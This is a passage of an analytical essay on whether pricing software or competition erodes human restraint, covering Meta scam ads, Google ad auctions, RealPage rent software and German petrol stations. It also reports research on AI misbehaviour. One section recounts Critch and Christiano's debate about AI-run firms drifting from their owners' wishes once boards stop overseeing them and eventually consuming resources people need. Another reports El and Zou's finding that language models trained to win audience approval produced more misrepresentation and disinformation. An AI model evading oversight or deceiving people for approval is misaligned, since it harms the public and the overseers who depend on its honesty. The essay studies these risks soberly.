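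After the reporting, the US Virgin Islands sued Meta in December 2025, and Rhode Island became the first state to sue over these allegations in October 2026 (Washenko, *Rhode Island sues Meta over its approach to scam ads*, 2026). Rhode Island accuses Meta of helping to create scam ads as well as profiting from them (Stanciuc, *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*, 2026). Three users made a similar claim about cryptocurrency ads in a class action (Kitson, *Meta sued over crypto fraud*, 2026). The claim about creating ads matters because Section 230 protects platforms from liability only for what other people post. The Consumer Federation of America is also fighting Meta over the reach of that law (MediaPost, *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads*, 2026).

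Meta asked a court to dismiss one suit, arguing that its terms of service don't promise the "impossible task" of keeping all misleading content from users (MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026)). Although no platform could catch every scam, the Chinese team's results suggest that Meta could have caught many more, as users argued to a federal appeals court (MediaPost's *Facebook Users To Court* (2026)).

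### How Google raised prices in an auction

On August 5, 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. He also found that Google had charged "supracompetitive prices" for text ads, meaning prices higher than competition would allow, according to a slide in the Department of Justice's *United States & Co-Plaintiff States v. Google LLC*.

Advertisers choose their own bids, but Google can still change what they pay. *How should AQ think about Pricing?* (2023), a January 2018 memo by Google's ads quality team that was published as a trial exhibit, lists "format pricing, squashing or reserves" as ways to do this. Format pricing charges more for ads with extras, such as additional links. Squashing reduces the advantage of ads that people are more likely to click. A reserve is a minimum price.

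To see how squashing works, suppose Google ranks ads by multiplying each bid by the predicted chance of a click. A florist bids $3 and has a 10% chance of a click, while a rival bids $2 and has a 5% chance. The florist wins and pays just enough to stay ahead, which is $2 × 5% ÷ 10%, or $1 per click. If Google treats the rival's 5% as 8%, the florist pays $1.60 per click, even though neither bid has changed and users see the same ad in the same place.

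Google's staff also designed a way to swap the order of ads at random, so that a leading advertiser would have to bid well above the runner-up to be sure of staying first. According to another exhibit, Google's *Randomization we can explain to advertisers* (2023), they wanted a system that could raise prices "in small increments over time" and hoped to avoid telling advertisers "we randomize" because of how it would look.

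In theory, randomly swapping ads with close bids can also sometimes help advertisers as a group. According to staff notes released by the Department of Justice, one employee said the random placements helped Google predict clicks, though another hadn't seen them improve ad quality. The stated wish to raise prices gradually is therefore better evidence of what Google wanted than the randomized design itself.

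### Testing what advertisers would tolerate

Google's staff raised prices in small steps and watched how advertisers responded. The 2018 memo describes two risks. Advertisers might lower their bids, which Google could detect and treat as the cost of the experiment. They might also become unhappy enough to move their budgets elsewhere, perhaps months later, when Google could no longer tell which change had driven them away.

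In an exhibit released by the Department of Justice (2023), Google staff wrote that there was "more juice in getting prices right (higher)" than in choosing better ads to show. They had seen advertisers recover about half of a price increase. At that rate, a change that initially brought in an extra $10 million would end up adding about $5 million. Staff called the part of a revenue gain that remained "stickage".

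These tests couldn't show how far prices could safely rise. When a colleague asked how the team knew what it could charge before advertisers moved their budgets, Thomas Iljic, who worked on the memo, replied, "simplifying a lot, we don't." According to another comment on the memo, managers generally wanted each change to increase revenue, and this approval process reinforced the upward drift in prices. So prices could rise through many small improvements even if nobody proposed a price increase.

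In January 2019, Prabhakar Raghavan, who ran Google's advertising business, asked Iljic why it was acceptable for the discussion to ignore where else an advertiser could buy similar traffic. At the end of the trial, a government lawyer argued that Google "does not even consider prices charged by its competitors", according to The Capitol Forum's transcript, *U.S.A. et al v. Google LLC* (2024). Judge Mehta agreed that Google set its prices without considering those of its rivals, a sign that competition wasn't keeping Google's prices down.

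### Google's defense and the appeal

Judge Mehta found that Google's text ads had become worse in two respects. Advertisers received less information about the searches that triggered their ads, and they could no longer opt out of Google's looser matching of keywords to searches. Both changes made it harder for a campaign manager to notice and reject poor matches. Google argued that advertisers were getting more for their money because its ads had improved, and a higher price per click can be a bargain if more clicks lead to sales.

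In September 2025, Judge Mehta ordered Google to disclose significant changes to its ad auctions (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (2025)). Disclosure may make it harder for Google to raise prices quietly, but the order doesn't cap them. The judge also let Google continue sharing search revenue with Apple and others, and the government has asked an appeals court to reverse that decision (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026)).

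Google wants the appeals court to overturn the monopoly ruling itself, arguing, "Competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws" (MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026)). Google and the Justice Department jointly asked for a hearing as soon as December 9, 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. Google has also told the trial court that enforcers are demanding more than the court's order requires (Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*).

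### Did managers also hold back?

Managers at both companies passed up some revenue. Google's memo mentions "discomfort among leadership" about deliberate price increases. Jeremy Kubica, who commented on the memo, thought Google's ads should remain better value than other kinds of advertising. By 2019, part of the pricing work was meant to keep the relationship between clicks and cost stable. Meta's managers set targets for reducing scams and, by Stone's account, kept a penalty that slightly lowered revenue. Meta employees praised a colleague who circulated a weekly report on the "Scammiest Scammer".

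Much of this caution also served the companies' own interests. Google's staff worried that unhappy advertisers would leave permanently, and an optimizer that maximized revenue over ten years might raise prices just as slowly. At Meta, managers focused on countries where they expected regulators to act soon. These decisions count as restraint if the metric is this quarter's revenue, but perhaps not if it is long-term profit.

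The Chinese anti-scam team is a better example of restraint because it gave up substantial revenue and its colleagues had warned of growing harm to users. Meta's systems could have enforced a stricter rule as easily as a lenient one, just as Google's auction could have used a lower reserve price. But as with the proposals to soften Facebook's feed, employees who wanted to do less harm needed approval from managers who were also responsible for revenue.

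## Rent-setting software and the leasing agents it overruled

Leasing agents and property managers used to set apartment rents, often after phoning nearby buildings to ask what they charged. In the early 2000s, large American landlords began using software to set rents instead. Some of the people who built and sold the software said openly that it would raise rents where staff hesitated to, which makes the case unusually direct evidence about human restraint.

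The best-known program is YieldStar, from the Texas company RealPage. RealPage bought its main rival, Lease Rent Options (LRO), in 2017 and later introduced a successor to YieldStar called AI Revenue Management. *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) estimates that landlords use these programs for about 4.2 million apartments, including more than 30% of apartments in buildings with at least 20 units.

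### From forecast to rent

The software prices each floor plan separately, meaning a group of similar apartments in one building. In outline, it works like this:

1. It collects applications, signed leases, renewal offers and expected vacancies from the systems landlords use to run their buildings.
2. It forecasts how many tenants will renew when their leases expire and how many new people will apply.
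3. It compares these forecasts with the number of apartments the landlord wants to lease.
4. It estimates how strongly demand responds to price and chooses a rent.
5. Built-in rules adjust the result. One limits the change from the previous day, and another raises the rent once the floor plan reaches its target occupancy.
6. A manager sees the recommended rent and accepts or reviews it.

Suppose ten leases are about to end and the software predicts that six tenants will renew, leaving four apartments to fill. If it predicts six applicants at $1,500 a month and four at $1,560, it recommends $1,560.

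YieldStar and its successor also used private data from competing landlords, such as the rents in signed leases, which can differ from advertised rents. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), the software used competitors' data to set minimum and maximum rents for each floor plan. The department alleged that recommendations could go above the maximum but not below the minimum. LRO relied on data that landlords typed in, which sometimes included private information about rivals.

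### "Way too much empathy"

RealPage hired Jeffrey Roper in 2004 to improve software it had bought from a large landlord, Camden Property Trust. Roper told ProPublica in 2022 that leasing agents sometimes hesitated to raise rents because they were often peers of the people they rented to. "We said there's way too much empathy going on here," he recalled, giving this as one reason for moving pricing decisions off-site.

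Andrew Bowen, a RealPage executive, told an industry conference in 2021 that "very few of us would be willing" to raise rents by 10% or more in one month if they had to do it by hand. Rents had by then risen by as much as 14.5%, and Bowen thought the software was driving the increases. Kortney Balas, who managed revenue for a landlord, said in a testimonial for RealPage that YieldStar "pushes you to go places that you wouldn't have gone".

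Bowen and Balas were promoting the product, so they had reason to credit it with rent increases that the market might have produced anyway. Roper's remark is better evidence because it explains a design decision and isn't flattering. But landlords could also have taken pricing away from leasing agents by giving it to headquarters employees who never met a tenant, so some of the loss of empathy may have come from distance from tenants rather than from automation.

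Agents also had other reasons to keep rents low. An empty apartment is costly and makes agents nervous, so many cut the rent by reflex to fill it. In an early test in Houston, the leasing staff wanted to discount some of Camden's townhouses because construction had closed the street behind them. The software recommended higher rents, and the townhouses rented for significantly more than the staff had expected. The staff had misjudged what people would pay, so a better forecast could have changed their minds even if they cared just as much about tenants.

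Tami Drougas, who oversaw three buildings in the Seattle area, is a clearer example of restraint. Drougas refused to use rent-setting software because "it takes the humanity out of what we do". One of Drougas's tenants, who paid $1,295 a month after a pandemic discount, faced a $50 increase. About six blocks away, a landlord that had adopted YieldStar asked a couple for about $400 more, a 33% increase on their pandemic-discounted rent, and they left the city. Two buildings are too few to show what the software did, and Drougas also had a business reason for moderation, since keeping tenants reduced expenses.

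### More turnover and more revenue

After Camden adopted YieldStar, its turnover rate rose by about 15 percentage points in 2006, but its revenue grew by 7.4%. Ric Campo, Camden's chief executive, told a trade publication a few years later that "driving revenue and pushing people out" had brought in $10 million. When ProPublica reminded him of the remark, he said it sounded awful and didn't reflect how Camden viewed its renters.

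Camden's experience fits the hypothesis that software removes restraint. Its owners had always wanted revenue, and the new system set rents to increase it at the expense of tenants who might otherwise have stayed. But rents and turnover change from year to year for many reasons, and Camden's figures include no comparison with similar buildings that kept manual pricing.

Another landlord, with more than 40,000 apartments, had aimed to keep 97% or 98% of them occupied in markets where it was a leader. Steve Winn, then RealPage's chief executive, told investors in 2017 that after adopting the software, the landlord operated at 95% occupancy and its revenue rose 3% to 4%. If all of that revenue was rent, the average rent must have risen by about 5% to 7%, because fewer tenants were paying it. Winn said executives found it "very hard" to accept a lower occupancy rate.

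The old occupancy target had spared tenants some of the rent increase, though the executives weren't necessarily being generous. They had apparently assumed that fuller buildings made more money, and RealPage persuaded them to pursue revenue instead of occupancy. Rents could have risen without any change in case-by-case judgment, because people had changed the objective.

### How often managers overrode the software

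RealPage says managers always had the final decision. In a public statement, RealPage (2024) said its customers had "100% discretion" to reject a recommendation and that it never punished them for doing so. It also said its software could recommend a higher rent, a lower one or no change, and never advised landlords to withhold vacant apartments.

Estimates of how often managers used this discretion differ widely.

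| Source of the estimate | What it covers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Former RealPage employees | Recommendations that landlords adopted | As many as 90% |
| Ryan Kimura, a former RealPage executive | Recommendations that property staff resisted | 10% to 20% |
| Attorney general of Washington, D.C. | Compliance with suggested rents | More than 90% |
| RealPage | Acceptance of recommendations for new leases | Less than 50% |

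Multifamily Dive reported the last two figures. They may count different things, since RealPage's covers only new leases. A manager who charges $1,550 instead of the recommended $1,560 has rejected the recommendation, but the rent is nearly the same. None of the figures measures how often managers wanted a lower rent rather than a higher one.

Kimura thought some resistance was healthy, because managers who accepted everything "basically have a blindfold on". Nicole Lott, who managed a building near Dallas, said YieldStar recommended steep increases because similar buildings in the area charged more, and leasing "slowed down to a crawl". After Lott and other staff asked for a review, the landlord raised rents more gradually. This overrode the software, but the staff had objected on commercial grounds, because they didn't think they could get those rents.

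The government alleged that RealPage worked to reduce overrides. According to the complaint, republished by GovInfo, declining a recommendation took more time and effort than accepting one. The complaint also alleged that RealPage's pricing advisors acted as a "check and balance" on property managers. If the allegation is right, the vendor's employees were checking the people who would usually be expected to check the software.

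RealPage has told US senators that its software removes human biases that can lead to illegal discrimination, ProPublica reported in 2023. This is a serious argument, because agents who feel for tenants as peers may feel less for people unlike themselves. Dutch officials who awarded student grants similarly favored some applicants over others.

### What rivals' data could add

Software could also raise rents by helping landlords act together, even if none of them had ever felt sympathy for tenants. In a hypothetical example, two buildings on the same street each have 90 occupied apartments. Each apartment rents for $1,500 a month and costs the owner $1,100 a month to run. If only one building raises its rent to $1,575, it loses 18 tenants, eight of whom move across the street, but if both buildings do, each loses only eight.

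| Rents | Building A's monthly profit | Building B's monthly profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge $1,500 | $36,000 | $36,000 |
| Only A charges $1,575 | $34,200 | $39,200 |
| Both charge $1,575 | $38,950 | $38,950 |

Even a ruthless manager at building A would keep the rent at $1,500, because that earns more whether or not building B raises its rent. A program that set both rents to maximize the buildings' combined profit would choose $1,575. Estimates of renters' behavior show a similar difference between raising rent alone and raising it together. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* (2024) uses figures from an earlier version of Calder-Wang and Kim's study, in which a typical building would lose about 4.8% of its demand if it alone raised its rent by 1%, and about 1.9% if all buildings did.

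Roper seems to have understood that landlords benefit when neighboring buildings charge higher rents. "If you have idiots undervaluing, it costs the whole system," he told ProPublica. RealPage replied that its software prioritizes a building's own supply and demand, and that phone surveys by staff who set rents manually could also lead to anticompetitive behavior.

Camden's early results are better evidence about human hesitation than about pooled data, because few rivals could have been using the same program. However, Roper had started building a warehouse of clients' data after joining in 2004, so Camden's 2006 figures may reflect some of that data.

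Private data can also raise rents without coordination, because a landlord who learns that demand is strong will charge more. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, are developing a method to distinguish this effect from collusion.

### Estimates of the effect on rents

Calder-Wang and Kim collected landlords' adoption dates from conference surveys, press releases and other sources, and matched them with rents and occupancy in the 50 largest metropolitan markets from 2005 to 2019. They knew of only one other empirical study of whether pricing algorithms collude in practice, which looked at pricing software at German petrol stations.

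They first compared buildings that used the software with similar buildings in the same city that didn't. During the recession of 2008–2010, the buildings with the software charged lower rents and had fewer vacancies. During the recovery of 2014–2016, they charged higher rents and had more vacancies.

This supports RealPage's claim that its software also lowers rents. Managers without the software charged more in the recession, which suggests that they were slow to change rents in either direction. If kindness were the main difference, they should have charged less then too. Empathy might still have contributed to their slowness when the market was rising.

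Next, Calder-Wang and Kim compared neighborhoods and found that where more landlords used the same program, its users charged higher rents and had more vacancies. Faster reactions alone wouldn't produce this pattern, but higher costs in those neighborhoods could.

To deal with that problem, the researchers modeled how renters in ten cities choose among buildings. They then calculated what landlords' costs would have to be if each landlord maximized its own profit, or if all users of a program maximized their joint profit. Real costs shouldn't depend on factors such as how many similar apartments are nearby, so the researchers could check which set of costs was more plausible. For the period before the 2017 merger, the test favored joint profit maximization among users of the same program. The researchers found no significant evidence of coordination between YieldStar's users and LRO's.

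The paper estimates the effect of coordination at an average of $25 per apartment per month in 2019. Calder-Wang and Kim's slides for a Federal Trade Commission conference six days later give $53. These are about 1.7% and 3.7% of the average rent of $1,431 in the ten cities. The size of the effect is evidently less certain than its direction, and Calder-Wang and Kim caution in the slides that the findings are "not forensic evidence of collusion or price fixing". The Council of Economic Advisers' estimate of the cost of coordination isn't independent confirmation, because it uses the earlier version's figures on demand.

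LRO's users also appeared to maximize their joint profit. This is hard to explain by private data alone, since Donald Davidoff, LRO's main developer, told ProPublica that the program used public market data to avoid concerns about collusion. Some landlords may have entered private data anyway. Using the same pricing method may also have been enough to bring rents closer together.

These estimates also leave out the effect of removing leasing agents' empathy. They compare the rents landlords would charge if each maximized its own profit with the rents they would charge if they maximized profits together. If agents used to set rents below their own landlord's most profitable level, the software could have raised rents to that level without any coordination. Nobody has measured that increase separately.

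Vacant apartments are weak evidence of coordination too. In an analysis published by PYMNTS, Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol explain that a landlord acting alone may leave an apartment empty for a while, hoping to rent it for more later. Landlords also gain less from coordinating when nearly every apartment is occupied, because a building with few vacancies can't take many tenants from a rival that raises its rent. This may explain why Calder-Wang and Kim's $25 is small.

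### Auto Accept and the 2026 judgment

The Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six landlords to the case the following January. It proposed a settlement with RealPage in November 2025, which a federal judge in North Carolina approved in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage paid no financial penalty, admitted no wrongdoing, and had already made many of the required changes (The Real Deal, 2025, *RealPage settles DOJ antitrust suit*). Before the judge approved the deal, the government had to defend it against criticism from a group that wanted tougher enforcement (Perlman, 2026, *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns*).

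Most of the judgment's terms concern data from competing landlords. With narrow exceptions, RealPage's software can't use their nonpublic data to calculate a rent. The company can train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from leases still in effect. It also can't survey landlords for private information or lead discussions of pricing strategy at its user meetings. A court-appointed monitor will check compliance for three years, and the judgment lasts for seven, although the government can end it after four.

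RealPage's Auto Accept feature applies a recommended rent without anyone approving it, provided the rent falls within certain limits. The complaint alleged that RealPage pushed its clients to turn the feature on. Under the Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025), RealPage can still offer Auto Accept, but each user has to set the limits individually, including the largest increase or decrease. If a manager allows changes of up to 3% on a $1,500 apartment, the software can apply any rent from $1,455 to $1,545 by itself.

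RealPage also can't penalize or obstruct overrides, reward landlords for accepting recommendations, or give its own employees incentives to get recommendations accepted. If the software limits how fast recommended rents can rise, it must limit decreases by the same percentage, which the landlord chooses. Recommendations must be able to fall below the software's minimum rent by as much as they can exceed its maximum.

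These rules protect a manager's power to show restraint but don't require anyone to use it. A landlord can set Auto Accept's limits so wide that nobody reviews a rent for months, and can still seek the highest revenue its own data support. This fits an antitrust settlement, because antitrust law protects competition between landlords and doesn't require them to be lenient with tenants.

Overrides also mattered in a separate suit by renters. The judge declined to treat the alleged scheme as straightforward price-fixing, which is automatically illegal, and chose a test that also weighs the effects on competition. According to *Algorithmic Pricing, Rising Rents, and the Future of Antitrust Law* (2026), one reason was the landlords' "incomplete delegation to the algorithm". Landlords therefore have a legal reason to keep people involved, even if those people seldom change a rent.

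The settlement could help researchers separate the two explanations for higher rents. If pooled data was the main cause, rents in buildings that use RealPage should fall relative to similar buildings now that the software can't use rivals' current data. If the main cause was that software lacks an agent's reluctance to raise rents, the gap between them should remain. RealPage made some changes before the judgment, so researchers would need to know when each one took effect.

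The judgment also lets landlords record in RealPage's software why they rejected a recommendation. Those records could show how often managers spared tenants an increase they expected them to pay, and how often managers thought the apartment wouldn't rent at the recommended price.

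## Competition or automation as the cause

Rent-setting software took pricing away from leasing agents who were reluctant to raise rents, but it may also have weakened competition between landlords, so the effects of the two changes are hard to separate. Competition and automation are also hard to separate in most of the other cases, because firms under pressure from rivals have more reason to automate. Some writers think this pressure is the real cause and would have ended restraint without any software.

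### Alexander's Moloch

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, gave the best-known version of this argument in the essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). He asks who keeps a system going if everyone in it hates it. His answer is Moloch, an ancient god he borrows from a poem by Allen Ginsberg to represent the fact that nobody in particular is responsible. *Notes From Moloch*, a set of excerpts, sorts the essay's examples into prisoner's dilemmas, such as overfishing, and races to the bottom. In all of them, the best choice for an individual makes the group worse off.

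One example that involves no software is a lake with a thousand fish farms. Each could earn $1,000 a month, but each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so they all earn nothing. If every farm runs a filter that costs $300 a month, each earns $700. A farmer who then switches off the filter earns $999, while the others drop to $699 and have the same reason to switch off theirs. A farmer who keeps the filter on out of conscience gives up $299 a month.

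Alexander also explains why competition hasn't already destroyed everything people value. Sometimes people have resources to spare, and even a ruthless employer has to let workers sleep. Companies also have to please their customers, and people can agree on laws that bind everyone. Alexander expects technology to weaken some of these limits. In a later essay, *Ascended Economy?*, he imagines robot companies with robot workers and owners, in which humans are irrelevant to most economic activity.

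*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that the argument assumes completely selfish people, and that the outlook improves a great deal if they are only 95% selfish. That change wouldn't be enough to save the lake. If being 95% selfish means that a farmer values a dollar of someone else's money at five cents, the farmer would count the others' combined loss of $999 as about $50, still much less than $299. But few markets leave as little room for restraint as the lake does. A firm with loyal customers or a large profit margin can give up some revenue and survive.

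### Critch and Christiano on who is to blame

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, developed a related idea in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). A process is agent-agnostic if it doesn't much matter who carries out each step, and robust if it continues when someone interferes with one participant. Critch's everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. Different people may lead at different times, and if someone wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. It can be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to keep one member away.

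Critch then tells several versions of a story about companies that automate their management. Managers lose their jobs first in one version, and engineers do in another. In a third, banks also automate to keep up with their customers. Every version ends with a network of automated companies that trade with one another and eventually use up resources that people need to live. Because companies that automate less fall behind in every version, Critch recommends reducing the competitive pressure as well as making each AI system safe. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, commented as tkgilbert that market structure, such as whether there are monopolies, regulation or unions, explains such failures better than the conduct of particular firms.

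Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, doubted that competition could cause this by itself. He replied that if each company's AI really served the shareholders, the shareholders would receive the proceeds, and an AI chief executive that saw a disaster coming would tell the board. Critch answered that boards would stop holding the meetings at which they corrected the AI, because the meetings slowed the company down. Each board would want the others to stop cutting these corners, but the boards would fail to reach an agreement. Christiano considers an AI that drifts from its owners' wishes when they stop checking to be a standard example of a badly aligned system, so better alignment would be the most direct remedy.

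They also disagreed about how much a firm loses by holding back. Christiano imagined an investor who reinvests 95% of their income in an economy where the average is 99%. Christiano estimated that the investor's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction of income reinvested, the investor's wealth grows about 6,900-fold, so their share falls by closer to a third, which helps Christiano's case. Critch worried that firms that ignored human values would gain many small advantages that would add up, though none would be large enough to alarm regulators.

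Businesses that handed metrics to optimizers also differed greatly in how much they stood to lose by showing restraint. Facebook detected no loss of activity when it stopped rewarding angry reactions, so competition is a poor explanation for why it took three years to stop. Google verified most of its advertisers, while Meta resisted the cost of doing so. But high-frequency trading firms couldn't compete if they waited for human approval.

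### Newsrooms that chased clicks by hand

If competition is enough to remove restraint, we would expect people to chase a metric even when they make every decision themselves. Sociologists have observed journalists doing this.

Caitlin Petre studied Gawker Media, a New York blog publisher, and The New York Times. She also spent time at Chartbeat, whose software shows editors how many people are reading each article at that moment. In *The Traffic Factories* (2015), Petre described how Gawker displayed its most popular posts on an office screen and tied bonuses to traffic. Writers could become fixated on the rankings. At the Times, editors could see traffic figures but reporters generally couldn't.

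Angèle Christin compared a news site in New York with one in Paris in *Metrics at Work* (2020). Both sites used similar software and wanted more readers. In New York, editors relied on click figures to make decisions, while many writers tried to ignore them. In Paris, editors had more mixed feelings about the figures, but writers followed them closely, partly because they saw a large audience as a sign that their work mattered to the public.

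Journalists can become preoccupied with a metric without handing any decisions to an algorithm. But competition doesn't fully determine how they behave, because newsrooms with similar commercial worries used the same kind of data differently. The Times reduced the influence of clicks by limiting who could see them, which suggests that its editors thought some ignorance was useful. Neither study can separate the effect of competition from the effect of seeing live numbers, since these newsrooms had both.

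### German petrol stations

The best evidence on how competition and automation interact comes from German petrol stations. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studies them before and after pricing software became widely available in 2017. A 2021 draft with the same title explains the method and gives the size of the effects.

German stations must report price changes almost immediately, so the researchers had minute-by-minute prices for about 16,000 stations from 2016 to 2018. Because they had no list of the stations that used the software, they looked at how many times a day each station changed its price, how large the changes were, and how quickly it responded to a rival's change. For each measure, they found the week when the station's behavior shifted most sharply. If at least two of the three shifts happened within four weeks of each other, they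 counted the station as an adopter. About 30% of stations qualified, and most of the shifts came in mid-2017, when the software was spreading.

Comparing these stations with the rest could be misleading, because a good manager might buy software early and also earn more for other reasons. Assad and colleagues therefore used an instrument, something that makes a station more likely to adopt the software but doesn't otherwise affect its profits. Their instrument was the share of a brand's stations that had adopted. If many have, the head office has probably chosen the software and helped its stations with training and costs, whatever the skill of any one manager. This method would fail if head offices changed something else about pricing at the same time. A different instrument, the quality of local broadband, gave similar but somewhat larger estimates.

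Adoption raised the average station's margin, the gap between its price and the wholesale price, by about 9%. The gain depended entirely on local competition.

| Stations in the postcode | Which adopted | Change in average margin |
|---|---|---|
| One | The only station | No significant change |
| Two | One of them | No change |
| Two | Both | +3.2 cents per liter, or about 38% |

The last figure is uncertain, since an undated abstract listed under Assad's name, apparently for an earlier draft, gives 28%. The pattern is better supported. In the published version, Assad and colleagues report that margins in postcodes with three stations also rose only if all three adopted.

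Stations with no other station in their postcode are the most informative about restraint. If their owners had been keeping prices low out of kindness, profit-seeking software should have raised them. Margins didn't detectably rise, and these stations' highest prices fell. The owners also seem unlikely to have restrained the software, because one supplier said that 80% to 90% of owners didn't change how its software operated by default. But drivers can fill up in the next postcode, so many of these stations weren't true monopolies. A small effect could also have gone undetected.

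### How software weakened a price war

Pairs of stations with software probably earned more because quick responses make price cuts unprofitable. Suppose two stations each sell 1,000 liters an hour at a margin of 10 cents a liter. One cuts its price by 2 cents and sells 1,600 liters an hour until the other matches the cut. Both then sell 1,000 liters an hour at a margin of 8 cents for the rest of a ten-hour day. If the rival takes six hours to respond, the station that cut its price earns €88 more that day than if it had kept its original price. If the rival's software responds in six minutes, the station earns about €195 less.

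The stations' behavior fits this account. After two rival stations had both adopted pricing algorithms, each was more likely to match the other's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow an increase. The more expensive station also undercut the cheaper one less often. Margins began to rise only about a year after both had adopted the algorithms, which Assad and colleagues take as a sign that the algorithms were learning to avoid a price war. They knew of no direct evidence that any of the companies had broken competition law, and the suppliers reveal too little about their software for outsiders to establish how it learns.

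This reverses the usual argument about competition. Competition had kept petrol prices low, and software raised margins by weakening it. Shared rent software may have done the same for landlords. Competition protects customers from harms they can see and avoid, such as a high price, but it can worsen harms that customers notice too late, such as a misleading headline, or that fall on other people, such as the waste in the lake.

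### Where each case belongs

The table sorts the cases by how strong the competition was and who made the individual decisions.

| | People decided | Software decided |
|---|---|---|
| Strong competition | Newsrooms that chased clicks; the German news site's editor; the day traders known as SOES bandits; brokers on the New York trading floor; leasing agents before rent software; neighboring petrol stations without software | High-frequency traders; the programs involved in the Flash Crash and Knight Capital's losses; autobidders; the German news site's algorithm; the Facebook, YouTube and X feeds |
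| Weak competition | Dutch student-grant officials; the New York exchange's former specialists; lone petrol stations without software | Google's ad auction; Meta's screening of advertisers; lone petrol stations with software; neighboring petrol stations that all adopted it; landlords who used the same rent software |

Some of these placements are debatable. A Facebook user can open another app but can't bring their friends along, so Meta faces strong competition for a user's time on a given evening but less for their whole social life. Meta also competes for advertisers, but rivals don't seem to have forced it to tolerate scams. Landlords and neighboring petrol stations move from the top left to the bottom right because software may have changed both how hard they competed and who set the price.

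Competition doesn't seem to be the whole cause, because the firms in the bottom row weren't restrained. Google kept raising its ad prices, and Meta disbanded its successful anti-scam team for Chinese ads. The people in that row weren't always gentle either. The grant officials shortchanged some students, and the specialists supported the market partly because they had to.

Automation does not seem to be the whole cause, because software should then have behaved worse than people facing similar competition. The SOES bandits were already sniping by hand, and the German news site's algorithm outperformed the editor only for readers it had data on. In the bottom row, lone petrol stations come closest to a clean comparison, and software made no detectable difference to their margins.

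### Language models trained to win an audience

Researchers have also run experiments that let them change one thing at a time. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two versions, and 20 people, all simulated by another language model, said which they preferred and why. El and Zou then trained each model on the winning versions and, in a variant, also on the audience's comments.

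A separate model checked the writers' work on new products, candidates and stories. The table gives the share of texts that model flagged before and after training with the audience's comments.

| Problem | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Sales pitch misrepresents the product | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Campaign statement contains disinformation | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Campaign statement uses populist rhetoric | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
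| Post encourages unsafe behavior | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |
| Post contains disinformation | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

The trained models won between 50.5% and 57.5% of their contests against the untrained versions. Problems became more common in nine of the ten comparisons, even though the models had instructions to be truthful. In one pitch, a trained model described a watch case as silicone, though the product description didn't mention the material. But most rates remained low, and Llama's posts contained less disinformation after training.

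El and Zou also showed real people pairs of Llama's sales pitches, and these people preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). This confirms that training made the pitches more persuasive to people as well as to simulated customers, but not that people were responding to the false claims.

El and Zou attribute the results to competition, but they varied whether a model had been trained to win approval, not the number of rivals. A monopolist could test pairs of pitches on its customers, train a model on the winners, and get the same result. The experiment is therefore better evidence about Goodhart's law than about markets. It also shows how deception can increase without anyone asking for it, much as Google's ad prices could drift upward.

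### A simulated platform with no rivals

In *Can We Fix Social Media?* (2025), Larooij and Törnberg simulated a platform with no competitors, advertisers or need for profit. Its 500 users were language models with profiles based on Americans who had answered an election survey. Over 10,000 turns, they could post about the news, repost other users' messages and follow one another.

The users sorted themselves by party. Larooij and Törnberg measured this by subtracting the share of follows within political groups from the share between them. The result was −0.84, so about 92% of follows were within a group. The most popular tenth of users had at least three quarters of all followers. Users who were more partisan had slightly more followers. The correlation was 0.11, so partisanship accounted for about 1% of the variation in follower counts.

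Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these problems can arise without a recommendation algorithm. But their basic platform had a simple one, which filled half of each feed with strangers' posts and favored those with more reposts. The version that showed strangers' posts chronologically is a better test. Attention became much more equal in that version, and the most popular user had 56 followers on average instead of 203. But users still sorted themselves by party, and the link between partisanship and influence became stronger.

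In this simulation, ranking by popularity explains much of the inequality but not the partisan sorting, and competition between companies explains neither. The sorting came from users' choices about whom to follow and what to share, which is close to what Critch means by an agent-agnostic process. When the software instead ranked posts with signs of empathy and reasoning higher, users followed a few more people from the other side and partisan users lost much of their advantage, but attention became more concentrated.

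Simulated people may behave differently from real ones. A language model asked to play a Democrat or a Republican may exaggerate how its training data portrays them, and that data includes posts that people wrote to do well in a ranked feed. Larooij and Törnberg got similar patterns from two other language models, but those may have learned the same stereotypes. Their simulation also left out whether users enjoyed the platform, so users could not leave out of boredom.

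*Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), co-written by researchers at Meta, exposed 13,835 simulated users to real posts from X and found that adding verified news increased their engagement with news. A comparable study of real people had found an effect in the same direction. This supports using simulations to choose which changes to test on people first, but it provides little evidence about whether real users would sort themselves by party as the simulated ones did.

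### Delay, reluctance and the cost of trying variants

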